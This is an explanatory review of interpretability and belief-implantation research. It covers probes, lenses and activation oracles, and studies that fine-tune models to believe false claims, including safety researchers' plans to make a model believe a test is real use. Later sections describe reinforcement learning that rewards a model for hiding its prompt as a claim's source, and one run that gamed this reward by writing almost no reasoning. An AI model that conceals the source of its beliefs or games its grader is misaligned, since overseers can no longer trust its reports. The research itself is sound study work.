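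Other labels worked no better. Mayne and colleagues marked documents as fiction, for example, or gave the claim a 3 percent chance of being true. In the smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12 percent to more than 97 percent under every label they tried. The effect can extend to behaviour. Another Qwen model was trained on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly. It picked up much the same behaviour whether or not a note at the top said that a model should never respond like this, though not every model did.

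Adding the true version of events, in this case that Noah Lyles won the race, reduced belief to 39.9 percent. New documents that put the denial inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", reduced it to 0 percent for one of the two claims tested and 7 percent for the other. The second claim was about an invented man, Brennan Holloway, who according to the documents was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was one when asked openly, but still tended to write "dentist" when it had to fill in his job. So many sentences had put his name near the word that the model associated the two. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, belief in that claim fell to 1.6 percent.

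The sentence about the lighthouse, "Reports that the lighthouse was sold are false", falls somewhere between these wordings. It contains a denial, but only after the complete claim "the lighthouse was sold". "The lighthouse was not sold" would be a better wording if the notice were going to be used to train a model. By the same reasoning, stamping "superseded" at the top of an old policy may have very little effect on what a model learns from training on it.

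A model can predict the documents well without believing the claim in them. Mayne and colleagues tested this with the claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They trained a model on the documents with repeated warnings, mixed with 150 questions about the claim and answers that denied it or did not mention it. The model learned to deny the eruption in conversation, and it predicted new documents of this kind as well as a model that believed the claim. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief quickly came back.

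A model can therefore learn from these documents and still treat the claim as false, but it stops doing so with further training. The researchers call this a bias towards representing claims as true and say they don't know where it comes from. One clue comes from an unpublished test in which they put a description of the claim in the prompt during training but did not train the model to predict that description. The model's belief in the claim did not rise, apparently because having the claim in the prompt let it predict the rest of the document without storing the claim.

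If this effect were as strong in pretraining, models should believe that Harry Potter is a real person, and they don't. Mayne and colleagues reply that many web pages also discuss him as a character in a book, which would work like denials inside the sentence. In an informal test where half of the documents asserted a claim and the other half denied it in this way, models did not believe the most outlandish claims.

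The training was also unlike pretraining. The model saw document after document about a single claim, whereas in pretraining such documents are scattered among billions of others, some of which contradict the claim. The researchers also trained a small add-on to the weights instead of all the weights. Changing the size of the add-on made no difference, but they did not try training the full model.

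That variety could teach a model which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after training on other data that confirmed the reliable sources and contradicted the unreliable ones. Models may never have learned what warnings around every sentence mean, perhaps because few web pages carry them. Mayne and colleagues made a small attempt to teach models what such warnings mean, with mixed to negative results.

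Retracted scientific papers are the closest thing to a natural experiment, because they often stay online with only a notice added at the top. In rough early trials, the team found cases in which a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. These cases are inconclusive, because the model may also have trained on copies from before the retraction.

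## Looking for a document's content in a model's internal states

If a model answers that Mira Dahl closed the port, a tester can't tell from the answer alone whether the model worked out who was in office on 9 May 2022 or just named the most prominent person in the notice. Researchers can look for further evidence by checking whether the model's activations contain the facts of the situation before anyone asks a question.

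### Fitting a linear probe

Testing whether a model keeps track of who runs a port requires texts in which the person in charge changes. The Orsel notice describes the whole succession in one sentence, so retelling it as a series of events helps.

| Sentence the model has just read | Harbour master | Is the newcomer in office? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas Reyk is harbour master of Orsel. | Reyk | 0 (no) |
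| Mira Dahl takes over from Reyk. | Dahl | 1 (yes) |
| The port closes for a day. | Dahl | 1 (yes) |
| Dahl resigns, and the post stays empty. | Nobody | 0 (no) |

The third sentence names nobody, so its label depends on what the text said earlier.

Four labels are far too few, so the tester writes several hundred such stories with different names and offices. The tester then runs the model on each story and saves the activations at every full stop, taking them from one of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation). Each saved activation is a vector h, which has 5,120 numbers in a model such as Qwen3.6-27B. A linear probe turns h into a probability p that the newcomer is in office, usually by logistic regression:

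p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

To compute w · h, the probe multiplies each number in h by its corresponding weight in w and adds up the results. It then adds b. Suppose h had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.4, the weights were 2 and 1, and b was −0.5. The total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p would be 82 percent.

The tester fits the probe by choosing the w and b that minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The tester then runs the probe on new stories with new names. If the probe does much better than guessing, the activations contain information about who is in office, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

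### What the probe may have learned by itself

The main objection to this method is that the probe may have learned to do the task on its own. Activations carry a lot of information about the words of a text, and a powerful enough classifier could work out from those words who is in office. Its success would then not show that the model had worked this out. Linear probes are popular partly because they can do little computation of their own.

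Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Their real task was to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Since the labels mean nothing, they assumed that a probe could learn them only by memorising which word has which label. They then defined

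selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 95 percent on the real task and 80 percent on random labels, while another scores 92 and 55 percent. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are 15 and 37 points. The second probe is better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy, because the first memorises so well that it might have reached 95 percent largely through memorisation.

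Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast. A linear probe and a small neural network with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, at 97.2 and 97.3 percent. But the linear probe scored 71.2 percent on the control task and the network scored 92.8 percent, giving them selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its method scored 74.5 percent on such labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning sign, but not enough on its own to rank methods.

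Random word labels also don't rule out some shortcuts. In the Orsel stories, the newcomer is never in office after the first sentence and always in office after the second, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position in the story. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. The control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position could help predict them. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For Orsel, the tester could also write stories in which the newcomer is turned down for the job.

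### Reading a described situation

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for something close to Kintsch's situation model in two early language models, BART and T5. One set of texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions, such as to drain one beaker or pour it into another. After fine-tuning the models on these texts, they used a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that first described it. This can work because BART and T5 process the input in both directions, so activations at early words can reflect later instructions.

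With T5, the probe was correct for 75.5 percent of the beakers, but it got all seven right only 14.3 percent of the time. On texts from a simple adventure game, it was correct for 96.9 percent of the objects. A probe on an untrained network was correct for 64.9 percent of the beakers and 74.5 percent of the game objects.

Li and colleagues also changed T5's activations to see whether this would change what it wrote. They took two texts that began identically, but one ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. The resulting combination of activations, which no text had produced, apparently represented both beakers as empty. After the change, T5's next instruction made sense for two empty beakers 75.4 percent of the time, up from 37.9 percent.

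The probe's 75.5 percent accuracy came almost entirely from easy cases. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) point out that 62.7 percent of the beakers still had their original contents when the probe was tested. Another 24.9 percent had been emptied, which a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is enough to establish. The probe was right about 86.8 percent of these cases and 3.1 percent of the rest. Testing with random labels would not have revealed this, because the probe was not memorising words. The copying experiment is stronger evidence, but it involved only emptied beakers, so it does not show that the models could follow harder changes.

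### How newer models keep track

Models have since become much better at following changes. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave people and models short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, then asked where one object ended up. When people had to write the answer, their accuracy fell from 87.2 percent for one object in one place to 65.0 percent for three objects with interleaved movements. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were nearly perfect at every level. The models had an advantage because the full text was available to them as they answered, while people had at most 40 seconds to read it.

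These results don't show whether a model updates a representation of the scene as it reads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers fitted two kinds of linear probe to the activations at the last word. One kind predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the last sentence.

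In CodeLlama-13B, the first kind of probe was right less than 30 percent of the time about objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. The second kind was right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes also could not read a box's updated contents at the end of the instruction that changed them. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model keeps no running record of all the boxes, and instead gathers what it needs about one box when it reaches the question.

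Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In their texts, Box R holds a rabbit and Box S a sock, and an instruction swaps the two. They copied activations between versions of a text that differed in one word, to see which tokens passed the information on. The model retrieved the sock directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, and used the information about the swap mainly when answering. If the model had updated its record of Box R after the swap, information about the sock should have reached the answer through that record. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) were enough to get 89 percent of the answers right.

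This differs from how readers are usually thought to work, updating a mental scene after each sentence. Such updating is less necessary for a model with the text in its prompt, because attention gives it access to every earlier sentence. In the Orsel stories, a probe might fail after "The port closes for a day" even though the model could easily answer a question about who was in office. A tester should therefore also collect activations after the question, and should not conclude from a failed probe at the full stop that the model didn't understand the story.

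The studies used open-weight models that are smaller or older than today's leading ones, so frontier models may store more of a document's content. Models do seem to represent some information about relations in a stable form. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a set of directions in the activations that encodes which entity goes with which attribute, and its overall structure remained when the researchers shuffled the texts.

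### Information that the model does not use

A probe can also find information that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for use, researchers change the activations and watch the output. They might copy activations from another text, as Li and colleagues did, or add a multiple of the probe's w to push the model towards one answer. They can also erase whatever the probe reads. For a probe with a single w, this means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

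h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The product w · h′ is then zero, so the probe gives the same answer for every text. If the model's own answers don't change, it was probably not using that information at that point.

Tang and colleagues gave a model the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2". A probe could detect that the jar had been removed by using the activations at "jar" or, somewhat more accurately, those at "2". Erasing this information at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at "2" did not. The model had apparently marked the jar as removed in general and did not use the record of which box it came from.

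That suggested a mistake the original test could not have revealed. If the hat is in Box 3, "Remove the hat from Box 0" should change nothing. But CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 percent of such cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49 percent. Erasing the mark restored the hat to the answer in 66 percent of CodeLlama's failures and 59 percent of Llama's. The same weakness could matter when a model reads a contract that cancels a clause in one schedule and keeps an identical clause in another.

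Interventions can also mislead. A large enough change to a model's activations, in any direction, will alter what it writes, so researchers compare their intervention with random ones of the same size. A change that is too small will have no effect even if the model uses the information. The altered activations may also be unlike any that a real text would produce, so the model's response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally processes text.

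### Truth probes

The probes described so far each look for one kind of fact. A truth probe looks for whether the model treats a statement as true, whatever its subject. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark collected activations from Llama 2 models as they read simple true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. Their preferred probe takes its direction from two averages:

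w = (mean activation for true statements) − (mean activation for false statements)

A probe built from statements about one subject, such as cities, often worked on statements about another, which would be unlikely if it had learned only facts about the first. Adding the direction w to the model's activations made the model more likely to call a false statement true, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

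Marks and Tegmark used short, uncontroversial statements. True statements of this kind are also widely believed, so the probe may be detecting whether a statement is widely believed rather than whether it is true. The difference matters for invented documents. Nobody believes that Mira Dahl succeeded Tomas Reyk, since neither exists, and a probe that responds to the statement might be detecting that it agrees with the notice or merely that it is plausible. The tester can partly control for this by including equally plausible false statements, such as "Tomas Reyk succeeded Mira Dahl".

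A truth probe also measures whether a model accepts a claim as true, not whether it understands the claim. This makes the probe useful to researchers who implant false claims by fine-tuning and want to know whether the model believes them.

### Turning activations into words

A probe can detect only what the tester chose to label, but other methods produce words directly, so they can reveal content that nobody was looking for.

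The oldest of these is the *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At its last layer, a model multiplies the activation by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that lenses apply this matrix to activations from earlier layers. The logit lens does so without correction, as if the earlier layer were the last one. Because layers can represent the same thing in different ways, the result is usually gibberish in early layers.

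Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change to an activation would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian matrix. They average it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

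J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here ℓ is the layer, t the position of the activation and t′ the position where its effect appears. The norm function rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

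The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it might not show a rare name such as Reyk, which a tokenizer may split into pieces. A token can also be ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "photo", which could stand for photoperiodism or many other words. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they mainly show the next word in the last few.

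The most serious limit for reading documents is that a list of words doesn't show how they are related. "Dahl succeeded Reyk" and "Reyk succeeded Dahl" might produce the same list. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Bag of Concepts?* with sentences such as those in which a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. They varied the word order and grammar, then used a linear probe to read who did what to whom from the activations at the end of the sentence. Guessing would score 50 percent.

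| What the probe could read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Only what the Jacobian lens leaves out | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random part, equal in size to the lens part | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Only the part the Jacobian lens picks out | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The part of the model's internal state that the lens turns into words contained less information about roles than a random part of the same size. A tester who relied on the lens could wrongly conclude that a model had represented the people in a document but not what each of them did.

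The highest figures also need some caution. Dawlah and colleagues fitted a probe on some pairs of people, such as doctors and nurses, and tested it on a pair it had not seen. On the full activations, it scored 28 percent, which is worse than guessing. The probe had evidently learned something specific to each pair rather than a general way of representing who does what.

The part the lens picks out sometimes matters for roles. Deleting its ten most active directions at the word for the person lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on who did what from 99 to 74 percent, while deleting random directions barely lowered it. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles.

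An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in whole sentences. Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues described the method in a paper of that name in December 2025. A tester could save a model's activations at "The port was closed on 9 May 2022" and ask the oracle who was in office. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover facts that fine-tuning had put into a model, even when the text the model was reading didn't contain them, which makes the method promising for studying documents a model was trained on.

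Hewitt and Liang's objection to powerful probes applies even more strongly to an oracle, which is itself a language model. It can draw its own inferences from activations that record little more than the words, and it can make up a fluent answer. Changing the names in the notice would show whether the oracle's answer depends on the activations, but not which of the two models inferred who was in office.

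### Whether the internal form of a fact affects later learning

How a model represents a fact can matter to a tester even though the model may not use all the information a probe can read. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) found a strong connection between how easily a linear probe can read facts and whether a model can build on them when it learns something new.

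They started from 70 relations that models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on some of the relabeled examples, presenting the labels as emblems in a fictional novel. The model learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab, but the training text didn't state that emblems depend on continents. They tested whether the model would also choose the crab for Munich, which was left out of the fine-tuning.

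Before the fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured two things about each relation. *Recall* was how often the model correctly completed sentences such as "Paris is located in". *Pre-linearity* was how accurately a linear probe could predict the continent from the activations at "Paris". To keep the probe simple, they compressed each activation to 16 numbers. They tested the probe only on places left out of its training, and subtracted from its score the score for always giving the most common answer.

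They did this with 11 open-weight models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the range of correlations across the models. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with success on new cases | The same, with the other measure held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

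A correlation of 0.9 means that pre-linearity statistically accounts for about 81 percent of the variation between relations. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.82 when the researchers held constant the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how common the names were in web text. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories made almost no difference in the one model they tested.

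The models' mistakes also matched the probe's answers more often than chance. If a model gave Munich the zebra, it had in effect put Munich in Asia. Such errors matched one of the probe's top three answers 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. They matched one of the original model's top three answers 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling. Most of the errors therefore had some other explanation.

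Mehri and Schütze call facts *active* if they support new learning of this kind and *inert* if a model can only recall them. A model could therefore answer every closed-book question about a handbook correctly and still fail to apply those facts when it learns a new rule that depends on them.

The result is still a correlation, and part of it may exist because the two measurements are similar. The probe learns from some places how to sort others by continent, and the fine-tuned model has to do nearly the same thing with animal names. Some relations may be easy for any method to learn from examples. A stronger test would change how a model stores one set of facts and check whether its later learning also changes. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with biographies comes close to this test, because rewriting the biographies changed both what a probe could read from a person's name and how many questions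 the model could answer.

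## Whether a model treats a document's claims as true

For some purposes, a model must accept a claim as true as well as understand it. A developer who trains a model on a new safety rule wants it to act on the rule even in tasks where nobody mentions it. Safety researchers also implant claims they know are false, such as the claim that a test is real use, to see how a model behaves when it believes them.

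Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a way to measure the *belief depth* of an implanted claim. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether the claim resembles genuine knowledge in the model's activations (representation). The first two tests are close to Dennett's intentional stance, which doesn't require the third.

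### Twenty-four false claims

A claim that contradicts a lot of training data should be harder to implant, so Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 claims into four classes.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F |
| Subtle: sounds plausible but is technically wrong | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and grows stronger |
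| A false version of an event before the model's knowledge ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted not to) |
| A false version of an event after the model's knowledge ends | 5 | The Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024 (it fell) |

Cakes are usually baked at 350°F. A model has presumably seen that figure in many recipes, so even an error of 100 degrees conflicts with its training data. The false claims in the last class contradict nothing in the training data. The true events were often surprising, so the model already treated the false versions as likely before anyone implanted them.

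Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, including reasons and consequences. The description fills some of the gaps the claim alone would leave, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed a different law.

### Three ways to implant a claim

Prompting is the simplest method. For each claim, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (text that comes before the conversation), and the researchers used the one that worked best.

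Direct editing calculates a change to the model's weights instead of training the model on text. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which takes instructions such as "for the optimal temperature for cake baking, replace 350°F with 450°F". It looks for a layer that holds the old fact, then records the layer's activations for the subject and for the new answer. It then calculates a change to the weights that makes the subject's activations lead to those for the new answer. To protect the model's other knowledge, it allows only changes that should keep the layer's response unchanged on a large sample of Wikipedia text.

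This kind of edit suits a simple fact, such as a country's capital, better than a story. The researchers had to break each story into single sentences, which were hard to write. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't say which amendment it was. A fuller sentence fixes this, but the activations at its key words also carry information about the rest of the sentence, which makes the edit less precise. Making many more edits per claim did not reliably help.

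The third method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes and then revises documents of many types, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all treat the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Each synthetic document began with a special tag, which Llama was not trained to predict.

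The web texts and the tag were meant to keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated contexts. Without them, a model trained on a false story about an ALS drug might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in health policy. The model can learn that the subject comes up after the tag, which makes it less likely to raise the subject elsewhere.

### Using the claim without being asked about it

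The tests of generality never ask directly about the claim. The cake claim gives one example of each kind.

| Test | Request to the model | Where the claim matters |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven | The temperature setting for cakes |
| Causal implication | What heat safety rules does a commercial bakery need? | How hot the ovens get |
| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from several assumptions) | Estimate bakeries' budget for maintaining equipment | How fast hotter ovens wear out |

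Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the world or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that fitted both. Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the implanted claims in all three kinds of test, though less reliably in downstream tasks when the claim was egregious. Direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one detail of a story without the rest.

Some of the inferences concerned topics only distantly related to the invented claims. One subtle claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked for an estimate of the tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance, the fine-tuned model cited the invented research as a reason for the programmes' growth. The edited model made its estimate without mentioning the research.

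The variety of the documents mattered here, as it did in the studies of augmentation. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. Variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the claim, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on the tests of generality.

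### Keeping the claim under challenge

Slocum and colleagues then pressured the models in several ways. They told a model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and told it to answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted claim. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions.

Models usually abandoned claims given in their prompts when challenged. A model whose prompt contained the false Kansas result repeated it when asked normally, but after the warning about fine-tuning, it answered that voters had defeated the amendment. The fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52 to 48 percent. In the debates, fine-tuned models often defended the false claims with supporting details from the invented documents. Claims inserted by direct editing also held up poorly.

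Fine-tuned models were less consistent about egregious claims. One model, trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning often led models to choose the false world for egregious claims when they saw full descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side.

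Thinking for longer made little difference. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the claims and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one response about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. A model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. This may reflect how developers train models to reason more than the strength of the beliefs, because such training gives a model little practice in questioning its assumptions. Beyond 1,200 tokens the model only repeated itself, so the experiment can't show what a model that makes better use of long reasoning would do.

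The fine-tuned models often abandoned the false claims they were trained on when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the facts. But the original model also accepted claims it otherwise treated as false, to a similar extent, when a search result supported them. So if a model changes its answer to match an authoritative source, that is weak evidence that its earlier belief was shallow.

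A model's robustness score on false claims also needs to be compared with its score on true ones, since it may back down from those too. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, using 300 questions and in-character answers for each. They then had the model assert false things the person would have believed, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether", told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. The model defended these claims 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true claims that the person would also have accepted.

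Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a longer form of character training that starts from a written description of the person's voice and worldview. The resulting model defended the false claims 62 percent of the time. Its truth probe scores for such claims rose by 0.12, compared with 0.05 after the lighter training, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Even the larger increase is small given how differently the two models behaved.

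### Implanted claims and truth probes

Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of probe. They fitted the standard kind, a truth probe, on ordinary statements and then applied it to the implanted claim. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false answer to a multiple-choice question as true and the correct answer as false. Prompting and fine-tuning both did well on this test, except on the most egregious claims.

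Prompted claims passed the probe test, which is odd because the same models abandoned them so easily. This is probably because the probe reads the model's state while the persuasive prompt is still in context, so the result reflects what that context supports. When the researchers added the instruction to scrutinise its beliefs, probe scores fell further for prompted claims than for fine-tuned ones. A standard probe reading from a single context is therefore poor evidence of a lasting belief.

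The adversarial probe is a harder test because it searches for any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true statements from false ones, then tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject.

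The 20 implanted true claims are a control. Without them, the probe could succeed by detecting whether a claim came from synthetic documents, rather than whether it is true.

This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only fine-tuned claims from the most plausible classes: all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers could not find a linear difference that separated these claims from genuine knowledge across subjects.

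Slocum and colleagues caution that an implanted claim can be distinguishable from real knowledge even if the model believes it, just as a person may remember which lecture a fact came from and still believe it. They found that the adversarial probe relied partly on a contrast between the normal and the unusual. The invented documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have been detecting their writing style. Asking a fine-tuned model whether it had any surprising beliefs was also a good way to find out what the researchers had implanted. But the probe also used internal features that respond to false statements and to hypothetical scenarios, and its use of these features is harder to dismiss as a matter of style.

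Other evidence confirms that fine-tuning changes a model's activations in ways unrelated to truth. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that models each trained on 40,000 documents about a single claim, including the one about cakes, had activations biased towards the subject of their training. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced this bias, but also affected how strongly the models believed the claim. Slocum and colleagues found such a bias even when a model was reading web pages about something else. Training a model on many documents about baking will therefore make its activations unusual whether or not it believes that 450°F is right.

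### A model that believes its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim in a marked field of its system prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and put the relevant claim in the field before each document. They trained the model to predict the document but not the field. They then put new claims in the field and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

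One of the claims is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A Fermi question then asks how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. The model counts as believing the claim only if it answers as though the claim were true and never mentions the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the thinking before it. An answer that begins "according to the provided facts" therefore doesn't count as belief.

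On simple questions about new claims, Qwen3-8B passed 9 percent of the time before this training, 65 percent after training on 100 claims, and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably helped. On false claims from two public collections, the model also improved with more training claims, but from a lower starting point.

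The trained model did nearly as well on causal questions and Fermi estimates as models fine-tuned on the individual claim, except when the claim was about an event after the model's knowledge cutoff. Claims about such events were the easiest to implant in Slocum and colleagues' study. In a prompt, they are among the hardest by this measure, because the model has no other information about the event and so tends to attribute the claim to its source.

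Sutradhar and Roger tested the model's belief by asking whether a false claim was accurate, then objecting twice, citing authoritative references the second time. The original model asserted the claim throughout in 0.6 percent of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 percent. The rate was higher still after fine-tuning on the individual claim.

Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing its prompt. A second model read each response, including the thinking, and gave a reward only if the response acted on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. This raised the belief scores further, on some tests nearly to the level reached by fine-tuning on the individual claim. In the conversations with two objections, the share of claims that survived rose from 47 to 55 percent.

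But the reward is almost the same as the test. Before this stage, a response that didn't mention the prompt was some evidence that the model treated the claim as its own knowledge. Afterwards, the model could equally have learned not to mention the prompt. Both would earn the reward, so researchers can no longer tell from the score which one happened. In one failed run, the model scored 100 percent by writing almost no thinking, which left it few chances to mention the prompt.

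Sutradhar and Roger therefore also used a measure that the reward did not depend on. At each token, they took the ten words that the Jacobian lens ranked highest in the model's middle layers and counted those related to falsity, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count just after the model read a claim in the marked field.

| Model | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
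| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained to believe the field, before reinforcement learning | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The readings were also low in the model after reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the belief score, but the training also lowered the count for false statements that were in the system prompt but outside the field, from 1.74 to a little over 0.3. Part of the change may therefore be a general loss of scepticism about prompts. After reinforcement learning, claims with more falsity words in the lens reading were less likely to survive the two objections, a relationship that was absent before that stage.

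The method also worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training, the model acted on about 90 percent of new claims, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of cases. It mostly followed the field as an instruction.

Fine-tuning a model on thousands of documents that confidently assert one invented claim apparently also makes it more likely to believe in other things that don't exist. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". The original model gave the invented things an average probability of less than 1 percent of being real. Models fine-tuned on one false claim gave them 34 percent, and the model trained to believe its prompt gave them 12 percent.

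### Understanding a claim without believing it

Sutradhar and Roger's measure is meant to test whether a model believes a document's claims, so a reply can fail even when it shows that the model understood the document. If a document says that New York is the capital of Canada, the reply "the document states this, but it is false" counts as a failure. So does "according to the provided facts, it is New York", although keeping track of where a claim came from is part of absorbing a document. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a claim in its prompt, it nearly always said where the claim came from. Its score of 9 percent is a sign of low belief but almost no evidence about its reading comprehension.

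Models can distinguish a document's answer from their own. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement such as "Paris is in England" and asked where Paris is. They instructed the model to rely only on the statement in one version of the prompt and to ignore it in the other. A model got credit only if it answered "England" to the first and "France" to the second. After fine-tuning on this task, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered both versions as instructed 85 to 95 percent of the time.

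Minder and colleagues also found a single direction in the activations that controls the choice. When they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the activations along that direction by hand, a fine-tuned Llama model still gave both answers correctly 83 percent of the time. The same direction also worked in a version of the model without the fine-tuning. This suggests that the model has access to both answers and a fairly simple way of choosing between them. However, the models did best when they could copy the answer from the text, and worse when the false statement was only one step in a calculation, such as working out (5 + 1)/2 after reading that 5 equals 9.

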